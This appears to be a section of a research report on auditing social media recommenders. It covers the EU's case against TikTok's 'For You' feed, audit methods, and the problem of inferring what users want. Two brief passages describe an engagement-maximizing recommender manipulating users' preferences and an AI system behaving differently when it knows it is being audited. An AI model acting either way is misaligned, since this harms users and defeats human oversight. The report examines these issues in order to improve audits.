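Another of New York's allegations bears more directly on stated preference. According to The News International's *TikTok allegedly used 'Placebo' safety tools on teens in engagement experiments* (2026), the lawsuit alleges that TikTok ran "ghost" and "placebo" experiments on thousands of children and teenagers who had tried to turn on a safety feature. Some allegedly received versions that did nothing, while TikTok measured engagement and advertising revenue. Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (2026) dates the tests to 2023 and notes that TikTok disputes the allegations.

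Controls that do nothing can make people feel more satisfied, so researchers need a dummy button to measure what a real one adds. Mozilla gave some participants in its YouTube study a button with no effect, but they had volunteered for research. The teenagers in New York's account had asked for protection and, if the allegation is true, believed they had it. In the 2021 holdout, TikTok withheld a change that users didn't know about. Here it would have knowingly overridden the teenagers' request, and an auditor wouldn't need to infer that it had gone against their stated preference. A court has yet to decide whether New York's account is accurate.

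### What the DSA makes platforms disclose

Leaks and lawsuits bring out documents by accident. The DSA requires very large platforms to produce some every year.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommenders, which criteria matter most, and why. They don't have to disclose the weights, whereas American flight reservation systems had to from 1984. A platform can comply by stating that it considers what users watch and like, but an auditor would learn almost nothing from that about how it weighs one against the other.

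Articles 34 and 35 require the platforms to assess every year how their services, including the design of their recommenders, contribute to systemic risks, and then to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Article 37 requires them to pay an independent auditor to check their compliance at least once a year.

TikTok's 2025 risk report, which Isola (2026) examines in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, discusses the recommender at length but doesn't describe its objective. TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing of some themes, which it calls "Concentrated Content", may harm wellbeing even if each video follows the rules. But it rates "Online Engagement Risks" only as one broad category, "Medium-High" before its countermeasures and "Medium" after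 them, so readers can't tell how serious it considers repetitive recommendations in particular.

Isola's most telling criticism is about the evidence for that improvement. TikTok's main countermeasure is a set of "dispersion" models, which are supposed to avoid showing similar videos in a row when their theme is permitted but may become a problem if repeated. The report doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok allows. To support the lower rating, it cites removals of videos that broke the rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that TikTok doesn't remove, so the number of removals can't show whether it works. TikTok also measures its user controls by how many people adopt them, not by how they change the feed. To test dispersion, TikTok could report how often users get a fifth video on a sensitive theme within an hour, with the models on and off.

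The 2026 reports and audits, which companies are still publishing, seem to pay little attention to what recommenders maximize. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, traced four topics through the filings of 12 services: age checks, generative AI, scams and the EU's guidelines on protecting minors. Ranking objectives aren't among them. They also built a public, searchable library of the reports, but it matches exact words, so a search for "rabbit hole" could miss TikTok's discussion of "Concentrated Content".

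Auditors sometimes contradict the companies that pay them. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row and rejected its reasons for not checking every visitor's age. But auditors judge companies against the duties in the DSA, which doesn't require platforms to give users what they would choose on reflection, so a platform could pass every audit with an objective that ignores those preferences.

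### Regulators turn to design

The European Commission enforces these duties, and in 2026 it began to criticize recommenders as part of a product's design. In February it provisionally found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a "highly personalised recommender system" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll, add effective screen-time breaks and adapt the recommender (SCL, *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*). In July it objected to similar features of Instagram and Facebook, including their personalized recommendations (MediaPost, *EU Commission*, 2026).

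These findings are weak evidence about ranking objectives because they treat several features together. If people struggle to stop using TikTok, the cause may be the ranking, the endless scrolling or the notifications. An endless feed could use any ranking objective.

The European Commission's fines against online marketplaces are less relevant to this question. The Commission fined Temu after provisionally finding in 2025 that the company had not properly assessed the risk of illegal products on its site. It also fined AliExpress €550 million in a case related to illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. Both cases show that the Commission will penalize companies for failing to manage risks, but they don't show what a social media feed maximizes. Neither does its provisional finding against Meta on 3 December 2026, which concerns scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily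 finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

### The case against TikTok's "For You" feed

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok had not properly assessed or adequately reduced the "rabbit hole effect" of its "For You" feed. Officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026).

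According to the European Commission, when someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, TikTok's recommender treats this as a sign of interest and shows more of them. The Commission argues that endless repetition can harm mental health when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. Its investigators chose to study videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos. The complaint is therefore about the sequence of videos TikTok recommends, not about a failure to remove individual videos.

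TikTok has tools meant to break up such sequences, but the Commission considers them ineffective. Officials told journalists that dispersion doesn't diversify the feed enough, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that "not interested" stops working after a while. The Commission attributes this last failure to the algorithm prioritizing viewing time "over [users'] choice to see less of certain content", according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). This is its most important claim about the objective.

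If that's correct, a regulator has identified a ranking objective that puts users' behaviour above their stated preferences. The independent tests of the button don't contradict this. They found that pressing it persistently usually works on TikTok, while the Commission is describing people who press it and then keep watching.

TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort how its platform works (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It also said it gives users "direct and intuitive control". TikTok hasn't explained publicly which statements are wrong, so outsiders can't weigh its denial against the charge.

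#### How much of the evidence is public?

The Commission spent two and a half years investigating TikTok. According to Martin, it obtained the company's internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. TikTok can examine the file, but outsiders have only a press release and what officials have told journalists. They don't know how the Commission chose the videos, what it compared them with, or how many users see long runs of them. Officials keep their test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which is sensible but prevents anyone else from repeating the tests.

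One official said that the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is reasonable for the legal charge, because testers can show that a safeguard fails by using it and seeing the same videos return. It is less reasonable for the claim that TikTok puts viewing time first, because a feed might also keep showing dieting videos after a user objects if its predictions are bad. The claim would be much stronger if it came from the internal documents, but the Commission hasn't made clear whether it did.

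The finding also doesn't establish that any particular number of people were harmed. The DSA requires platforms to deal with risks, so the Commission only has to show that TikTok handled a foreseeable risk badly. TikTok had already acknowledged the risk of repetition in its own risk reports, which helps the Commission's case.

#### Would removing viewing time help?

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to choose videos, make its controls easier to find and use, and test its algorithm regularly. *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson said TikTok would have to change its business model in Europe.

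An invented formula shows what the proposal on viewing time could do:

score = expected minutes watched − 20 × probability of "not interested"

Suppose a user watches each dieting video for 0.8 minutes on average but has a 2% chance of marking it "not interested". The same user watches each cooking video for 0.3 minutes on average and never marks one "not interested".

| Rule | Dieting video | Cooking video |
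|---|---|---|
| Current formula | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Without viewing time | −0.4 | 0 |
| With viewing time, but three times the penalty | 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 | 0.3 |

The dieting video wins under the current formula and loses under both alternatives. TikTok could therefore respect the user's objection by giving it more weight, while still using viewing time to rank videos. But a regulator could more easily check a ban on using viewing time. An auditor could run twin accounts that differ only in how long they watch each video. If TikTok had stopped using viewing time, their feeds should differ no more than those of accounts that behave identically. A larger penalty for the objection would be much harder to verify without the formula's weights.

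The ban would also have drawbacks. Many people rarely press any buttons, so without viewing time TikTok would know little about them. It might rely more on likes and comments, which are engagement signals too. The Commission's main complaint is about wellbeing, but its proposed remedy mostly gives more weight to what users say they want. These goals conflict when someone with an eating disorder asks for dieting videos, though they agree for people who want to escape a rabbit hole.

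TikTok can now reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Ströbele Romero reports that the Commission would rather fix the problem than impose a penalty, and that DSA cases have no fixed deadlines. The Commission is separately investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026).

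The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would forbid platforms to rely "solely" on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. Twitter's 2023 formula might already have complied with the "solely" wording, because it also penalized tweets that people were likely to ask to see less of.

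## Can an observed effect be traced to the ranking objective?

The European Commission accuses TikTok of putting viewing time above what users ask for, and TikTok denies it. Outsiders who haven't seen TikTok's internal documents can examine only the feeds. To attribute what they find to the ranking objective, they would have to rule out other possible causes.

### Seven other explanations

If a fifth of a teenager's feed is videos about extreme dieting, the platform's ranking objective may be the cause. The table lists seven other possible causes, each with an observation that would favour it over the objective.

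| Alternative explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Creators are posting more dieting videos | The topic's share of all available videos has risen as much as its share of the feed |
| The teenager seeks them out | The teenager watches just as many through search, or in a feed that isn't ranked by engagement |
| The teenager follows dieting accounts | The recommender picks these accounts' dieting videos no more often than their other videos |
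| The platform predicts the teenager's reactions badly | The videos disappear after clear, repeated feedback |
| The videos are popular with everybody | New accounts with no history get them just as often |
| Moderation rules have removed competing videos | The share jumps for all users on the day the rules change, whatever they have watched |
| Advertisers pay for them | The excess disappears when the auditor leaves out paid posts |

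Advertising is the easiest alternative explanation to check. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025) found that accounts that watched every YouTube Short to the end received advertisements at regular intervals, most often every fifth video. An auditor who compared such an account with one that skipped through videos might mistake these advertisements for a difference in ranking, but could identify them by their regular spacing.

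The supply of videos is harder to separate from the ranking objective. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) found that YouTube Shorts recommendations stayed on topic more for broad themes, such as Russia and China, than for narrower ones, such as the South China Sea dispute. YouTube may have had fewer videos to offer on the narrow themes. But supply can itself depend on the objective, because creators make more of whatever a platform rewards. If dieting videos multiply because the recommender favours long viewing, an auditor who adjusts for supply will subtract part of the effect they are trying to measure. Adjusting for follows carries the same risk, since the experiment on X found that the algorithm changed whom people followed.

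Popularity also overlaps with the objective, because a recommender that maximizes likes will tend to favour posts that many people like. Popularity is an alternative explanation only if the same posts would have spread as widely under other plausible objectives.

A recommender can also skew a feed without having that skew as its goal. The recommender simulated in *Auditing the audits* ranked tweets only by the predicted chance of a like or a retweet. Its objective didn't refer to politics, yet tweets by far-right French legislators appeared 69.6% more often than in the chronological feed. An outsider who saw only that figure might have suspected a deliberate boost.

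X showed extra right-leaning posts to personas on both political sides. Morosini and colleagues describe this as consistent with a "level effect", a shift in everyone's feed, rather than personalization. A level effect doesn't show that the ranking objective is responsible, because popular posts from strangers, a moderation rule or a manual boost could also shift everyone's feed.

A platform's own explanations don't help much either. TikTok gives users reasons for recommending a video, but Masood and colleagues cite a sock puppet audit that found a significant number of these explanations illogical.

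### Why a ranking doesn't reveal the weights

Prediction error is the most difficult alternative to exclude, and a small example explains why. Suppose that a platform ranks items by:

score = w × chance of long viewing + (1 − w) × chance that the user calls the item worthwhile

Here w is the weight on long viewing, between 0 and 1. The platform has two items to rank.

| Item | Chance of long viewing | Chance that the user calls it worthwhile |
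|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A ranks first if 0.6w + 0.2(1 − w) > 0.4w + 0.5(1 − w), which simplifies to w > 0.6. An auditor who knows these chances and sees A on top might conclude that the platform cares more about viewing time than about what users find worthwhile.

Now suppose the platform wrongly predicts a 0.45 chance that the user will call A worthwhile. A then ranks first whenever w > 0.2. So a platform with w = 0.3 and this bad prediction puts A first, and so does a platform with w = 0.7 and perfect predictions. The user gets the same disappointing feed from both, but the first platform needs a better model and the second needs a different objective.

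More items narrow the range only if the predictions are sound. In a second pair, C has chances of 0.7 and 0.1, and D has chances of 0.4 and 0.6, so C beats D only if w > 0.625. An auditor who sees A above B and D above C would conclude that w lies between 0.6 and 0.625. But if the platform overestimates how worthwhile both A and C are by 0.25, the same two rankings put w between 0.2 and about 0.45. Random errors would tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a consistent tendency to overrate attention-grabbing videos would not.

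Even with perfect predictions, an auditor can't learn everything about the objective from rankings. Doubling every weight leaves the order unchanged, so rankings can reveal only the ratio between weights. An item that does better on both measures ranks first whatever w is, so its position provides no information about w. And if people always found the videos they watched longest the most worthwhile, every value of w would produce the same feed, and users would have no reason to care about w.

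### Changing one signal at a time

Auditors can use twin accounts that differ in one action to learn which actions a recommender responds to. In *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, Boeker and Urman (2022) ran such pairs in the summer of 2021, about 20 times for each scenario. Each pair used the same computer and IP addresses in the same country, so neither the computer nor the country could cause a difference. Following a creator changed the feed most, then liking a post, then watching it for longer. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated the audit, watching for longer had the largest effect.

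The YouTube Shorts study varied only viewing time. Some accounts watched every video for the same short period, while others watched videos relevant to a topic for longer. A language model rated the second group's recommendations increasingly relevant to that topic as the chain went on. This is fairly direct evidence that YouTube responds to viewing time.

These experiments measure how a user's past actions change the feed. They don't measure the weights in the ranking objective, although people often read them that way, because those weights apply to the actions that the platform predicts next. For example, a recommender that maximizes only likes might learn that people who linger on a topic tend to like videos about it. When an account lingers on cooking videos, the recommender raises the predicted chance of a like on those videos from 2% to 5% and fills the feed with them. An auditor would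 find that viewing time has a powerful effect on the feed, even though its weight in the objective is zero.

The effect of following a creator can also mislead an auditor, because on many platforms a follow adds the creator's posts to the pool of candidates, and so may change the feed before any posts are scored. Boeker and Urman's ordering of factors by influence is therefore useful to someone who wants to change their own feed, but we can't infer from it what TikTok maximizes.

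Observing a feed can also change it. *AutoLike* (2025) describes a system for automated audits of the TikTok app that identifies each video by acting like a user about to share it. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this because TikTok might treat it as a sign of interest. They instead intercepted the app's network traffic and found a way to request an account's next 200 videos without reporting to TikTok whether the account had watched them. If every account in an experiment pretends to share every video, comparisons between accounts may still be valid, but the extra signals could mask the one under study.

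### Making two objectives disagree

An auditor learns more when rival objectives would lead to opposite results. Kaplan and colleagues created such a situation in their test of TikTok's "not interested" button. Their accounts watched each video on the unwanted topic before marking it "not interested", so each video produced both a sign of interest and a rejection. Other accounts with the same history skipped these videos within two seconds.

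The accounts that watched usually received significantly fewer videos on the topic than the accounts that skipped, and in the remaining runs the difference was not significant. If viewing time simply overrode the button, the accounts that watched should have received more.

This is good evidence against the crudest version of the Commission's charge, that TikTok ignores the button whenever viewing time suggests interest. It doesn't rule out a more realistic version, in which someone rejects one dieting video and watches the next ten. Auditors could test that with the same cloned accounts by having some press the button after every second video they watch, some after every fifth and some after every twentieth. The rate of pressing at which the topic stops becoming less common in the feed would show roughly how much viewing cancels one press. That figure would describe the whole system rather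 than a single weight, but it would address users' complaint.

The speed at which a platform learns can help distinguish bad predictions from disregard for users' wishes. In the first phase of the experiment, accounts searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results and then kept watching the topic in their feeds. Over the next 200 videos, the topic made up 38% to 44.5% of what they received, compared with 1.5% to 8.5% for accounts that skipped everything. TikTok evidently detects interests quickly. If a platform did this but took thousands of videos to register a rejection, the delay would be hard to attribute to the difficulty of predicting what people want. Its engineers could still argue that interests often return, so a cautious recommender should keep testing for them.

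Real users can supply pairs of items that engagement and user preference would rank differently, which accounts run by researchers can't. An auditor with ratings like those in Milli and colleagues' Twitter survey, and good estimates of engagement, could find tweets that people engage with but don't want and tweets that they want but rarely engage with, then check which kind the platform ranks higher. The auditor could leave out pairs that engagement and the ratings would rank the same way, because they can't distinguish the objectives.

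### When the weights change on a known date

None of these designs changes the ranking objective, because only the platform can do that. When the platform does change it, an outsider who is recording feeds at the time gets a natural experiment. Facebook, for instance, cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero in September 2020.

Comparing feeds before and after the change wouldn't be enough, since the news changes too. An auditor could instead compare posts that attract many angry reactions with otherwise similar posts that don't:

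effect of the change = (change in exposure to angry-reaction posts) − (change in exposure to similar posts)

Suppose the first group falls from 12% of the feed to 8%, and the second from 12% to 11%. The estimated effect is then −4 − (−1) = −3 percentage points. To rule out the possibility that creators had adapted to the new weights, the auditor could compare only posts published before the change.

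This design is hard to carry out in practice. Platforms rarely announce such changes, and the public learned about this one more than a year later. By then an auditor would need old records of feeds, which some donated histories could provide. Platforms also change many things at once, as Meta did around the 2020 election, so the auditor may measure the combined effect of a new weight and other adjustments. But if the date is right and nothing else changed, this design gives stronger evidence about the objective than any number of sock puppets, because the objective itself changed.

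### Guessing the recommender from what people do

Another approach is to build several candidate recommenders and see which best fits the data. *Auditing the audits* allows a rough comparison. Its simulated recommender amplified legislators' tweets by 11.8% to 107.8%, while the figures the paper cites from Twitter's study all exceed 100%. So likes and retweets alone don't reproduce Twitter's results. The paper suggests that hand-written rules, such as a reputation score based partly on an account's age and followers, might explain the gap. The simulation also left out posts from strangers, so the mismatch doesn't prove that Twitter had a different objective.

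Guidotti, Donabauer and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recognizing Social Media Recommenders Under Absent Recommendations*, turn this kind of comparison into a formal method that doesn't require any record of what people saw. For each candidate recommender, they simulate what it would have shown every user. They then train a neural network to predict users' next actions from their past actions and this simulated exposure. The candidate that leads to the best predictions on new data is the most plausible one:

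R* = the candidate R with the smallest −Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, R)

Here xᵢ is what user i did in the past, yᵢ is what the user did next, and P is the probability the trained network assigned to that action. Suppose a user next watches a betting video. If the network assigned this a probability of 0.5 under one candidate and 0.1 under another, the losses are 0.69 and 2.30, so the first candidate explains the action better. The method adds up these losses over all users.

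To test the method, Guidotti and colleagues needed data from a network whose recommender they knew. Such data are rare, so they used DBLP, a database of computer science research with more than 5 million papers and 36 million citations, as a stand-in for a social network. They trained a model of how its authors form connections, then used it to simulate new connections under recommenders they chose. The table gives the results when the true recommender was LightGCN, which recommends items based on what similar users chose.

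| Candidate | Average loss | Standard deviation across five tests |
|---|---|---|
| LightGCN (the true recommender) | 0.090 | 0.058 |
| NAIS, which recommends items similar to past choices | 0.145 | 0.090 |
| "Hindsight", which uses authors' actual later behaviour | 0.155 | 0.095 |
| Popular papers, adjusted for topic | 0.412 | 0.110 |
| No recommender | 0.428 | 0.053 |
| Most popular papers | 0.477 | 0.204 |

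The method picked the right candidate, and Guidotti and colleagues report that it did the same for the other recommenders they tried. It clearly separated personalized recommenders from simple popularity lists. The lead over NAIS is much less certain, because the difference of 0.055 is smaller than the variation between tests.

The method is far from ready to audit TikTok. Researchers choose co-authors for reasons that have little to do with a feed, such as who supervised them. Guidotti and colleagues also generated the test data with their own model, and its simulated people were probably more regular than real ones. The method always selects one of the candidate recommenders, even if the true one isn't among them. And LightGCN and NAIS are different techniques for predicting what users will choose, so telling them apart doesn't reveal whether a company is maximizing viewing time or satisfaction.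 An auditor could include candidates with each of those objectives, but they might lead to very similar behaviour. Guidotti and colleagues claim only that hidden recommenders can be "partially inferred" this way.

### The other unknown: what users want

An auditor who recovered every weight would still need to know users' interests to show that the system is misaligned with them. Most platforms and many audits infer these interests from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behaviour can determine those interests on its own.

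They divide a person into two parts. A reward function R gives the value that the person places on each action in each situation. A "planner" p turns those values into behaviour, and includes all of the person's biases and weaknesses. Behaviour π is what comes out:

p(R) = π

The observer sees only a person's behaviour, the policy π, and wants to infer their reward function R. But for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner, meaning a way of turning rewards into actions, would produce that behaviour from that reward function. If someone watches betting videos every night after midnight, for example, that behaviour alone doesn't show whether they want to watch them.

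| What the person wants | How the person acts on it | Does a feed full of betting videos serve them? |
|---|---|---|
| To watch betting videos | Does exactly what they want | Yes |
| To avoid betting videos | Always does the opposite of what they want | No |
| Nothing in particular | Watches regardless | It makes no difference to them |
| To avoid betting videos | Usually does what they want, but gives in when tired | No |

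All four descriptions fit the viewing record perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that scientists' usual preference for the simplest explanation doesn't justify rejecting the second and third, although most people would find them absurd. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Reversing both takes only a few extra symbols, so "wants to watch and acts on it" and "wants to avoid and acts against it" are about equally simple. The third description is among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a preference for simplicity counts against the fourth, which is the kind psychologists would take seriously, because it needs a detailed account of when and how strongly tiredness matters.

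The solution is to add normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people value, or how they fail to act on those values, that observation can't supply. People make these all the time, and often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally. Kleinberg and colleagues made one when they split the user into a reflective self and an impulsive self and identified the user's interests with those of the reflective self. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) makes another by defining considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control.

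Asking users doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because answering a survey is also behaviour. An auditor who trusts the answers assumes that people know what they want and report it honestly. That seems much safer than assuming that people want whatever they click on, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. A sensible auditor would state the assumption and check whether the verdict changes under a different one.

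Preferences also change, and a recommender may help to change them. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that a recommender trained to maximize engagement has an incentive to do this, since users with more predictable tastes are easier to serve. If a year of betting videos turns a mildly curious person into an enthusiast, the feed fails when judged by the person's old preferences but passes by the new ones. Meta-preferences are people's preferences about their own preferences, such as not wanting to become someone who loves betting. An auditor could ask users about these before the year begins.

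The example with items A and B has the same structure as Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, with the platform's objective as the reward function and its predictions as the planner. The company has the objective's weights on file, but no such record exists of a person's interests. Access to the platform can therefore show what its objective is, but not what its users' interests are.

### Can black-box evidence be enough?

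Researchers disagree about how much an audit can achieve by looking only at inputs and outputs. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) regard this black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit of any AI system. They argue that other kinds of access are less conclusive on their own, because the same training data or objective can produce models that behave quite differently. Someone who reads only the design documents therefore can't be sure what users experience. Output tests examine the system in use, don't expose trade secrets, and still work after the company rebuilds its software.

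Morosini, Cen and colleagues apply a similar argument to X's published code. They note that the patterns auditors look for often emerge from optimization and can't be found by reading the code.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to query a system and see its outputs. Their strongest point for recommenders is that black-box access prevents auditors from studying components separately, so they can't tell which stage of the recommender put a dieting video on the screen. They also warn that results depend on which inputs the auditor tried. A platform may also behave differently when it knows it is being audited. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have access to the system's inner workings and to "outside-the-box" information, such as documentation and internal test results, which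 can help trace a problem back to a decision.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits can't reveal developers' intentions and often need supplementing. Both papers discuss AI systems in general, and Casper and colleagues draw many of their examples from language models, which an auditor can question thousands of times, starting fresh each time. An auditor can't restart a user's feed like that, so black-box audits of recommenders are weaker than the ones Cen and Alur have in mind.

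Casper and colleagues have the better case on the narrow question of whether the ranking objective caused an effect. The objective is a design decision, and the A and B example shows that even flawless observation of a ranking can leave the objective undetermined. But their preferred evidence wouldn't be enough by itself. A document stating that viewing time has a large weight doesn't establish that the weight is why a particular teenager sees dieting videos. Establishing that requires ranking the same videos with a different weight and checking whether the dieting videos change position.

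How much the uncertainty matters also depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test in which the starting hypothesis works like a legal presumption. If a court presumes that a platform's objective is harmless, an auditor who can't tell a bad objective from bad predictions loses. If the law instead requires the platform to show that it has dealt with a known risk, the same inconclusive evidence counts against the platform.

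A regulator could also avoid the question of the objective by setting a rule for outputs. For example, it could require that after a user marks three videos on a topic "not interested", the topic's share of the feed fall by at least half within the next 100 videos. An auditor with cloned accounts could test compliance without knowing the weights. A platform that broke the rule would have to fix the feed whether the cause was a bad objective or a bad prediction.
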